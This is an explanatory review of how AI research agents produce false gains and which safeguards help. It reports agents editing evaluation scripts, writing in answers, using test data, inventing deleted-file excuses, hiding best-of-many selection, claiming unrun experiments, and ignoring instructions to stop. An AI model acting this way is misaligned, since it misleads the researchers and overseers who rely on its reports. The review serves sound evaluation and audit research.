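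The check is strict because a single wrong answer failed a paper, and each paper was checked with about 18 questions on average. Some of the faults were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-examined the published verdicts, mention a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. But relaxing the rule makes little difference. If a paper could pass with 90% of its answers correct, 104 of the 135 would still fail.

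People then read the records of 64 runs to find how the errors arose. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four groups of settings at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked the completed runs against this faulty schedule. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An error like this produces a false claim of completed work without any intention to deceive.

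### How far to trust the judge

The judge that failed 114 papers was GPT-6 Astra, a language model that was also the best-scoring agent. It graded each paper four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the opinions of the scientists, who each read three anonymous papers on their own problem. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had met its goal, and about 80% of the other weaknesses they identified. This is good evidence that the judge detects the faults an expert would notice, but weaker evidence about how often it reports faults that aren't there. The scientists were not asked to audit the papers' integrity.

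Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the integrity verdicts more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. The original judge had passed six of these and failed 24. Opus 5.5 passed 12, accepting seven of the 24 and rejecting one of the six. If those proportions held for all 135 papers, Opus 5.5 would have failed roughly 85, compared with the original judge's 114. The sample is small, so the estimate of 85 could easily be off by 20 or more, and nobody has established which judge is more accurate.

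Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open models last. This makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra ranked first merely because it was grading its own work. The Claude judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the same follow-up, two authors also took 256 numbers from 18 papers and tried by hand to trace each one to the experiment it was supposed to describe. They excluded 45 that were settings rather than results, and could not support 53 of the remaining 211. Only six of those 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files, but the papers presented them as something else. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error, and another reported a single seed's result as the average of three.

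The sample deliberately included many easily traced numbers. After correcting for this, roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked proper support, and about four in five of those came from the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the usual fault is careless reporting rather than invention. That fits the evidence, but a misplaced number can do as much damage as an invented one. For example, one agent reported the baseline's accuracy of 0.9992 as the accuracy of its new quantum method.

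### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger project in which agents handled numbers better. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues ran 936 agents in 35 human laboratories for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from saved outputs, and reproduced every one they tested.

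An audit that only compares the numbers in a paper with the numbers in its output files can miss a flawed experiment. It could have missed the flaws in four submissions to a journal founded by a group of agents. The journal's editor, also an agent, read the code behind three of them. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, the agent behind the fourth submission checked it, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

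A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Reviewers concentrate on whatever looks doubtful, so these figures are not failure rates for the papers.

The agents were worst at explaining what their results meant. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof of no effect. This is a basic statistical error because a small experiment can easily miss a real improvement. An agent that makes this error will discard good ideas, while a keep-if-better loop has the opposite problem of accepting useless ones.

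The evidence that the project's agents produce rigorous research is thinner than Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) suggests. The article summed up the project as showing that agents produce rigorous research but still need human guidance. Two Gemini models, reading only the text, compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months and rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour. In a separate test in the same project, all 21 set-ups in which a language model judged text alone failed a simple check involving scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

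### How much of this is unfair comparison?

The failures in the two large audits fall into three groups. The counts overlap, because one paper can belong to all three.

| | ResearchArena (117 papers) | Into the Unknown (135 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Two of the study's authors per paper | A language model |
| Planned or claimed work never done | 28 | 68 |
| Numbers contradict the record | About 44, including wrong settings | 85 |
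| Weak comparisons | At most 58, plus uncounted use of old baselines | 29 to 59 |

For Into the Unknown, weak comparisons include misreported baselines, misleading comparisons or conclusions, and the use of held-out data during development. The judge recorded these faults 59 times. The separate counts that Lee and colleagues give for each agent show that the faults involve at least 29 different papers. So between 21% and 44% of the papers had such a fault, or between 16% and 27% if the misuse of held-out data is excluded. By contrast, 63% had numbers that contradicted the record.

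The true share is probably higher among papers that claim an improvement, because about half of the 15 problems asked an open question, such as where a method stops working, and had no single score to improve. The integrity check also leaves out failures to meet the scientist's requirements for reproducing the baseline, which occurred in at least 69 of the 135 papers. Some of those agents may only have failed to document what they did, but others had no sound baseline to compare with.

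For ResearchArena, 58 is an upper limit, because an underpowered study may have treated both methods equally but tested them on too little data. The community of 936 agents had less opportunity for unfair comparisons. Maier reports that in continual learning, the community's most popular subject, 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of human papers at major conferences. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem.

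None of these audits retuned the baselines, although researchers exposed most of the false gains in human work that way. Many of the recommender papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-tested would probably have passed an integrity check. An agent can likewise report every number correctly even though it gave its own method 50 tries and the baseline only one.

InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026, came closer to testing for this. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that broke the rules was removed.

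## Can AI systems predict which research ideas will work?

A useless idea can get a lucky score only if someone tests it, so an agent that recognised bad ideas in advance would report fewer false gains. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 ideas work, and when every idea was tested once, 64% of the positive results were true. Suppose the agent first filters the ideas and judges each one correctly 77% of the time. It keeps 77 good ideas and 207 useless ones. Testing these in the same way gives about 62 true findings and 10 false ones, so 86% of the positive results are true. The agent misses 18 good ideas that it would otherwise have found, but it runs 716 fewer experiments.

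### Ratings before and after the experiments

One possible way to filter research ideas is to have experts judge written descriptions of them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A language model rewrote the human and AI ideas in one style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing who had written them.

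The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10). They also expected the agent's ideas to be slightly more effective (5.47 against 5.13), but that difference could be due to chance. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since on average they ranked their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The ratings were very noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to distinguish the ideas the other group rated best from those it rated worst. The scores did this with 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best language model judge reached 53.3%.

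Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
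|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

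Some of the fall is probably also luck, because noisy scores tend to move back towards the average when measured again. The 24 AI ideas started with an effectiveness score of 6.00, while the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, below their group's average of 5.10. A complete return to those averages would explain about 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas, leaving about 1 point unexplained.

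The reviewers' comments suggest two reasons for the rest of the drop. Before the experiments, several reviewers had scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, whereas afterwards they could see the results. They also noticed faults afterwards that they had hardly mentioned before, including comparisons with only the simplest baselines. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. The problem with the ratings is more general, because the experts' scores for an idea mostly correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished project.

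### Predicting the winner of a published comparison

A model trained on past results might do better. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled each pair with the method that won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77.0% of the time, compared with about 51% before fine-tuning. An answer counted only if the model chose the same method after the order of the two descriptions was swapped.

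Wen and colleagues also asked human experts about 45 of the pairs, with five experts per pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Each percentage has a standard error of about seven points, so the model is probably more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because they were selected using their results on the same pairs.

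A small model can reach a similar score. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights. It scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. On leaderboards from outside language research, the fine-tuned versions of the model scored at most 49%.

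Whether 49% is good depends on the chance baseline. Mule and colleagues use 25%, the expected score from flipping a coin separately for each order, since both answers must be right. A model that guesses at random but keeps the same choice when the order changes would score 50%. The fine-tuned models were consistent on more than 85% of the original test pairs. If they were equally consistent in the new fields, random guessing would score about 43%.

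### What false gains teach a predictor

Wen and colleagues had students check the extracted examples against the original papers. Over four rounds, the share of wrong labels the students found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The labels therefore match the papers closely, but a label is still wrong if a paper's method won only because the baseline was under-tuned. The re-tests of recommender systems and image classifiers suggest that such errors are common in some fields.

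Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong. Take 1,000 pairs, each with a newer and an older method, where each side would win 500 times under fair comparison. If the errors are random, a predictor that picks the true winner every time agrees with only 800 labels, so its measured accuracy is 80%. More generally, a predictor with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

$$0.8a+0.2(1-a)=0.2+0.6a.$$

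A measured accuracy of 77% would then mean a true accuracy of 95%. Random errors make a good predictor look worse than it is.

Now suppose that all 200 errors favour the newer method. The labels give it 700 wins instead of 500.

| What the predictor picks | Agreement with the labels | Correct under fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The true winner every time | 80% | 100% |
| The reported winner every time | 100% | 80% |
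| The newer method every time | 70% | 50% |

The best predictor now scores lower than one that has learned to reproduce false gains. A predictor with a measured accuracy of 77% could have a true accuracy as low as 57%, if it agrees with all 200 wrong labels, or as high as 97%, if it disagrees with all of them. An agent that used the second predictor in the table to choose newer methods would pick 700, and 200 of those would not be improvements.

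Random label errors average out in training. If the training data contain 100 similar pairs in which the older method is better, about 80 will be labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly, and the model can learn the right answer from the majority. Wen and colleagues reduced random errors further by requiring at least three benchmarks per pair and taking a majority vote.

Errors that favour the newer method don't cancel in this way. A baseline with a bad learning rate may lose on every benchmark in the paper, so the vote is still wrong. In the example, all 200 errors are among the 500 pairs that the older method should win, so 40% of those labels are wrong. If the errors were spread evenly across fields, a model could still pick the right winner in most cases, though it would be too optimistic about new methods. But weak baselines are concentrated in particular fields. Where most papers on a kind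 of method report a false gain, most of the labels for that kind of method are wrong, and more training data will make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues tested for a bias towards newer ideas. The model was about as accurate when the newer idea had won as when the older one had, so it wasn't simply choosing whatever was new. However, they used the labels to determine which idea had won, so a predictor that reproduced every false gain in those labels would score 100% in both cases and pass the test.

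Most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version explained its choices by calling an idea "more recent", though neither description contained a date. Mule and colleagues reply that recent ideas are often stronger. They may be, but published scores don't separate real progress from the extra tuning that new methods tend to get.

Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out. These researchers had not invented the ideas, so they had less reason to favour them. The model got 21 pairs right, or 63.6%, well below 77%. The drop could mean that it had partly learned authors' habits. But it had scored almost the same on the 45 published pairs from language research, so that field may simply be harder to predict. The result could also be luck, since random guessing would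 do at least as well about one time in 12.

### Learning from experiments instead of papers

Agents now run enough experiments to supply labels that don't depend on what authors chose to publish. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 895 programs that agents had written for 26 tasks and used their measured scores to make 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, without special training, picked the better program in a pair 61.5% of the time. Always choosing the more complicated program was right 50.8% of the time. The model picked the best of several programs only 31.1% of the time.

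Newer models are better at this, though the tests differ. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 then read each change and predicted the new score. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the measured outcomes ($R^2=0.49$). Under a simple statistical model, an agent that ran only the idea Opus ranked highest in a long list would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

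The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the changes Bansal and colleagues tested were meant to make the score worse. Anyone who knew which changes were meant to help could have predicted the direction of the effect correctly up to 74% of the time. An agent's real list contains only changes meant to help, which are harder to tell apart. Each change was also run only once, so seed noise limits how accurate any predictor could have been.

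AI systems predict results better when they have records of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 results from nine research set-ups and gave Claude Opus 5 some of them before asking it to rank untested changes. With records from the same set-up, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77. With records only from other set-ups, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of tests. In an autoresearch run limited to 24 experiments, records from the same set-up increased the best gain by 15.8%, and records from other set-ups increased it by 11.6%.

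Correct records can still lead to wrong predictions. In one case, a simple method that looks up similar past changes predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because most such changes had helped elsewhere. Those gains were real, but only relative to programs with a different optimiser. The variant made nanochat, which already used Muon, worse by 0.036. Opus, working without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

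Basing labels on measured results removes the authors' influence, but some comparisons can still be unfair. In these data sets, the label records whether a change beat one particular starting program. If that program has a bad learning rate, a change that only compensates for it gets the same label as a new idea that produces an equal gain.

A predictor may also be too coarse to judge small gains. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict what a program would print, including its validation score. The predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of new programs, but hill-climbing agents keep many edits that improve the score by far less than 5%. Whenever the model predicts a new best score, Ko and colleagues' agent sensibly runs the program to check the score before accepting it.

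An agent can also choose experiments well by learning as it goes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks. A separate agent wrote all the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favoured the humans in one way, because it used the best of at least two expert attempts on each task but averaged the model's runs. Final scores came from test data that the model never saw.

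### Training idea generators on results

Developers can use a predictor's scores to filter ideas, and also as the reward for training a model to generate them, as Wen and colleagues propose. *IdeaReward* (2026) presents such a reward model and tests it against peer reviews, later impact and annotators' preferences. These are all less direct evidence of how an idea would do in a fair comparison than a benchmark score is. On the test pairs based on reviews and impact, eight general-purpose reward models scored between 44% and 52%.

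Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used the results of actual experiments instead. In one approach, they showed language models the scores of earlier ideas and asked for better ones. In a task to train a small model to solve maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the small model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student in a Stanford course (68.8%). The gain is very unlikely to be noise, but the winning entry was largely hyperparameter tuning, and the baseline had not been through the same search. Si and colleagues did not test whether the gains held on other data or larger models.

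They also trained an idea generator, using each idea's measured score as its reward. The average score improved, but the best score in each round did not. On a task of training a small language model, the generator increasingly proposed two simple changes, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging saved copies of the weights. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Both changes ran reliably and earned a decent reward. If the reward came from a predictor trained on published wins, training would probably push the generator towards the kinds of ideas that had been compared against the weakest baselines.

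## Which rules for running experiments prevent false gains?

The easiest safeguard is to tell the agent not to pursue a higher score for its own sake, but this has worked badly. Agents in BaitBench still took shortcuts in 54% of runs after the researchers had told them not to, and Arcadia's agents went back to resubmitting the same text each time someone told them to stop. Other safeguards restrict what the agent can access, or set conditions that a gain must meet before anyone reports it, but each prevents only some kinds of false gain.

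### Keeping the test data away from the agent

AGENT4SCI began with a pilot that had almost no safeguards. An agent received the papers, original code and released data for 12 tasks from five benchmarks published in 2025, and tried to improve the published scores. *Automating ML for Science* reports severe evaluation gaming on five of the 12 tasks.

The gaming took four forms. The agent reported its method's score on a favourable part of the test set as the main result. It used information from the test data to choose models or hyperparameters. It edited the evaluation script, invented a new protocol, or declared the official metric wrong. Finally, it wrote answers directly into its program, copied predictions from earlier runs, or claimed that someone had accidentally deleted the legitimate saved models.

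The researchers point out that none of this requires bad intent. Scientific code often lacks a clear metric, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script, so an agent has to fill the gaps and may do so in its own favour. Such gaps reasonably explain why an agent might use an odd metric, but they are a poor explanation for a false story about deleted files.

For the main study, people first repaired each benchmark and reproduced its baseline. In each run, the hill-climbing agent then worked for 12 hours in a sealed environment that contained training data and, where available, validation data, but no test data. A separate evaluation agent loaded the saved models in a second environment, which shared no files with the first, and scored them with the standard script. Finally, an auditing agent checked the logs and code of the whole run for the four kinds of gaming and any other misconduct,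 and it flagged none of the 80 runs.

A drop from five in 12 to none in 80 is far too large to be luck, but the pilot and the main study are not a controlled comparison. The tasks were different, and the main study also repaired the code, fixed the data splits and removed the test data. Only ten of the 497 papers in one conference track passed the benchmark selection, which required open code and a usable held-out set among other things, so the messiest projects never entered the study. To find out which change mattered, someone would have to run the same agent on the same tasks and add the safeguards one at a time.

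The clean record also depends on how well the auditor detects gaming. Auditing agents from three companies re-read 40 of the 80 runs and again flagged nothing, and all three caught the gaming in the five pilot cases. But five cases are a small test, since an auditor that misses 45% of gaming would still catch all five about one time in 20. Removing the test data is the more dependable part of the protocol because it works even if the auditor is poor.

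The main drawback is the human labour. The researchers had to write training pipelines for three benchmarks that lacked them, and two people checked every task. A smaller drawback is that the agent must hand over a model that someone else can run. Gemini's first run left no usable model on seven of the 20 benchmarks, so the researchers repeated the whole search, in one case taking five attempts.

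The repairs also uncovered problems in the human work. The original protocol for CarbonGlobe, the forest carbon benchmark, used the test set to choose which version of the model to keep. When the researchers used validation data for that choice instead, the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, partly because it now had 10% less training data. In GTPBD, a benchmark for mapping terraced farmland, the public test set lacks images from five countries with some of the hardest terrain. The published baseline scored 57.16 on the full test set, while the reproduced baseline scored 69.87 on the public images. An agent that ran the baseline unchanged and compared its score with the published one would have reported a gain of almost 13 points.

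Hiding only part of the evaluation takes fewer resources. In Scientist World, which Lu and colleagues built without human reviewers, a typical task has 16 visible measurements and 16 hidden ones. However, the leaderboard averages the two halves, so a gain on only the visible data still raises the score by half its size. Reporting only the hidden half would fix this without extra measurements. Scientist World also separates the agents that build a task from the one that gives final approval. Later agents sent work back at least once on 37% of tasks. Builders evidently make many mistakes that other agents can catch, but nobody counted the mistakes that every agent missed.

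### Giving the baseline the same effort

A tuning-only control corrects for an under-tuned baseline, which a hidden test set does not do. It gives the baseline its own search over settings, with the same time and hardware as the agent. Any gain that the control also reaches came from better settings. In AGENT4SCI, the control recovered between about a tenth and nearly half of the agent's gain, a share that readers could not have worked out from the scores alone. The control doubles the computing required, and each search in AGENT4SCI could use up to 96 processor-hours.

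The control also needs a fair range of settings and a competent search method. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tune small neural networks that steer a spacecraft. One task was to meet a target in orbit, and the other was to dock without entering a forbidden sphere around the target. As a control, they ran random search over the same settings for about the same number of trials.

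In the first task, the agent's best network ended 0.094 metres from the target on average, against 0.635 metres for random search. But the agent trained that network for longer than random search was allowed to train its own, and Jain and Linares acknowledge that this explains part of the gap. In the docking task, random search never produced an acceptable network in 24 trials. It switched off a safety filter in more than half of them, and every network without the filter entered the sphere. The agent kept the filter on throughout. A person tuning by hand would have noticed the problem after a few crashes, and TPE would probably have learned to keep the filter on too, so beating random search here is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

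A baseline can also be out of date. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that spent 1 hour 42 minutes and $9.86 trying to improve on a known mathematical result. The search was about to beat a record of 215, but an audit step found that a better solution was already public. Without the audit, the agent would have reported a rediscovery as a new record. This check takes little work when the best existing result is easy to look up, but it can't show that an existing baseline would do better if someone tuned it.

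### How many runs does a comparison need?

Once both methods are tuned, the comparison still has to overcome seed noise. The number of runs this takes follows from a short calculation. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a single run's score and $d$ the true difference between two methods. If each method gets $n$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

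The usual test calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the methods are equally good. The researcher also wants to detect a true difference 80% of the time. For that, $d$ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, or above it, 80% of the time. So

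$$d=(1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=2\times 2.8^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of $s=0.4$ points across seeds and the researcher wants to detect a gain of 0.5 points. Then $n=16\times(0.4/0.5)^2\approx 10.2$, so each method requires 11 runs, for 22 in total. The formula assumes $s$ is known, and estimating it from the same runs requires about one more run per method.

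Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the same formula to a seed-to-seed spread of five percentage points. Detecting a five-point gain then takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes 99. Many published gains in that field are about two points, but almost nobody runs 99 seeds.

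By the same formula, the smallest difference that an experiment with five seeds per method can reliably detect is $s\sqrt{16/5}$, or 1.8 times the noise. On the H100 version of autoresearch, where Gao and colleagues measured noise of 0.001 bits per byte, confirming a gain of 0.001 takes 32 five-minute runs, or two hours and 40 minutes. Confirming a gain of 0.0005 takes almost 11 hours, longer than the agent needs to try a hundred edits.

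These numbers assume roughly normally distributed scores and a single comparison chosen in advance. *How Many Random Seeds?* warns that a test can give the wrong error rate when its assumptions fail. This applies to the fine-tuned models that sometimes collapse, since one bad run can move an average by several points.

### Crediting a gain only above the noise

Jain and Linares built a rule of this kind into their spacecraft agent. They trained a fixed baseline configuration with ten seeds and calculated the standard deviation of its scores. After the search, they retrained the leading candidates with ten fresh seeds. They credited a candidate only if its new average beat the baseline's average by at least two of those standard deviations. In the docking task, the network also had to stay safe with every seed.

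| | Meeting a target (metres from target) | Docking (score, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline configuration, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Best single run in the search | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Credited configuration, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Gain in noise units | 15.0 | 5.2 |

When Jain and Linares reran configurations with fresh seeds, the winner changed in both tasks. In the docking task, the configuration with the best single run scored 0.33 on that run but averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds (lower is better). A wider network averaged 0.38 and replaced it. Without the extra runs, they would have reported the lucky 0.33 and kept the worse network.

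The two-unit threshold is stricter than it looks. With ten runs on each side and equal noise in both configurations, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 noise units. A useless change would then pass about four times in a million, but a real gain of one noise unit would pass only about 1% of the time. The threshold works for gains of five or 15 units, but an agent that improves a model through small edits would have to discard nearly all of its real progress.

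Both headline results cleared the threshold easily, so the experiments do not show how well it stops false gains. The threshold also does not test whether a comparison is fair. When Jain and Linares undid the agent's edits one at a time, they found that only two mattered in the docking task: using more recorded demonstrations and training for longer. The improvement is real, but it came mostly from extra data and computing time, which a fair comparison would have given the baseline too.

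Undoing edits one at a time can also mislead. In the other task, five of nine edits mattered, and the remaining four seemed useless. But when Jain and Linares removed all four together, the average distance from the target rose from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so they put the four edits back.

*PACE* (2026) tests statistical rules more directly, using agents that modify themselves. A plain keep-if-better rule accepted an average of between 13.3 and 20.7 changes per run. When the researchers rechecked these changes with the model's random sampling turned off, 72% to 100% were false improvements. Three different statistical rules each accepted fewer than one change per run. With the smallest model, keep-if-better lowered accuracy on held-out data by 4.9 points, while the *PACE* rule left it at the starting level. The damage was less certain with a larger model and absent with the largest. Since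 unchanged accuracy also means that the agent found nothing useful, this experiment shows that such rules block false gains but not that they accept real ones.

Rerunning only the doubtful cases takes less compute. Gao and colleagues had their agents accept any gain above two noise units immediately, rerun smaller gains once with a second seed, and reject everything else. The reruns also supplied the noise estimate, so it needed no separate experiments. But one rerun is weak protection. Suppose the stored score is accurate and the rerun only has to beat it again. A useless edit gains more than two units 2% of the time and a smaller amount 48% of the time, and half of those smaller gains pass the rerun. The rule therefore accepts 26% of useless edits, compared with 50% under keep-if-better.

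### Releasing fewer scores

Fresh seeds do not protect a validation set that an agent has queried hundreds of times. Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed score-chasing only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, their agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks. It helps explain this result that the best score's average gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. If no submission makes a real improvement, cutting their number from 100 to ten reduces this gain by only 40%.

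The Ladder leaves the number of submissions unlimited and restricts what each one reveals. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for competition leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and keeps a record of the best error rate shown so far.
2. When a team submits predictions, the organiser calculates their error rate on the hidden data without revealing it.
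3. If the new error rate is lower than the recorded one by more than the step size, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step, shows it to the team and records it.
4. Otherwise, the team sees the old score again.

Suppose the recorded error rate is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.193 gets the answer 0.20, because it has not improved by a full step. A later submission with 0.184 gets the answer 0.18. With this step size, a team can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many times it submits. From each of its other submissions, the team learns only that the error rate did not improve by a full step, which gives it little information to use in later submissions.

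With $k$ submissions, $n$ hidden items and a suitable step size, the Ladder's worst error grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This bound grows much more slowly with $k$ than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ of an ordinary leaderboard, but it is loose. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items, and ignoring constant factors, it is 0.16 for the Ladder and 0.50 for an ordinary leaderboard. An error of 0.16 is still larger than any realistic gain, so the case for using the Ladder in practice depends on experiments.

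In their experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares the new predictions with the best previous ones item by item, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. If exactly one of the two predictions is correct on 10% of 4,000 items, the required improvement is about half a percentage point. They attacked the Ladder with many random submissions, combining the lucky ones by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard based on 4,000 labels ended up showing a highly inaccurate score, whereas the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the luckiest of the random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that honest competitors would lose little. Neither experiment involved a research agent.

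The fixed-step Ladder would also stop agents from discovering the right answers by changing one prediction at a time, as Wen and colleagues' agents did. One answer among 4,000 moves the error rate by 0.00025, far less than a step of 0.01. The self-adjusting version is weaker here because its step shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical. An agent that corrects two answers at once improves by $2/n$, which exceeds the required improvement of about $1.4/n$, so it would see the new score.

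Teams of agents can need more hidden data than a single agent. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Nine agents that share their findings are in effect one participant with nine accounts, so they would need nine times as much hidden data. Giving the whole team a single Ladder avoids the need for extra data, but each agent then learns less about its own work.

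### Requiring evidence for every claim

The safeguards so far don't help if the experiment was never run, as was the case for many experiments in the audits of AI-written papers. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that reports a result only if there is a record of the run that produced it.

EviBound has two gates. Before a run, the agent must write a contract that names the run's identifier, the files it will produce and the measurements it will record. The first gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate looks up the identifier in a separate experiment log, checks that the run finished, and confirms that the files named in the contract exist. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that each measurement falls within a stated range.

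Chen tested three versions of the system on eight short tasks. With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of them. With only the second gate, Chen counted false claims on two of the eight tasks. With both gates, Chen counted none, and total time rose from 24 to 26 minutes (8.3%).

The drop from 100% to 0% exaggerates the benefit. The prompt-only version did not have to log its runs, so a task could succeed and still count as a false claim. Chen's description of the two failures in the middle version also indicates that the second gate caught both. The first gate therefore prevented some wasted runs, but it may not have stopped any false reports. Each version attempted each task once. Chen argues that repeats are unnecessary because a log entry either exists or doesn't, but an agent can behave differently on another attempt.

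A gate like this would catch much of the work that agents claimed but never did, a problem in 68 of the 135 papers in Into the Unknown. It would miss a real number with the wrong label, such as one seed's result reported as the average of three, unless the contract specified how to calculate the number. It would also accept a badly tuned baseline if the agent had logged the run.

The contract could also require the list of seeds and the number of tuning trials for each method. A reader could then see if one method had 50 tries and the other had one. Ding and colleagues found that of 24 research systems, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

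### Loose screening, strict confirmation

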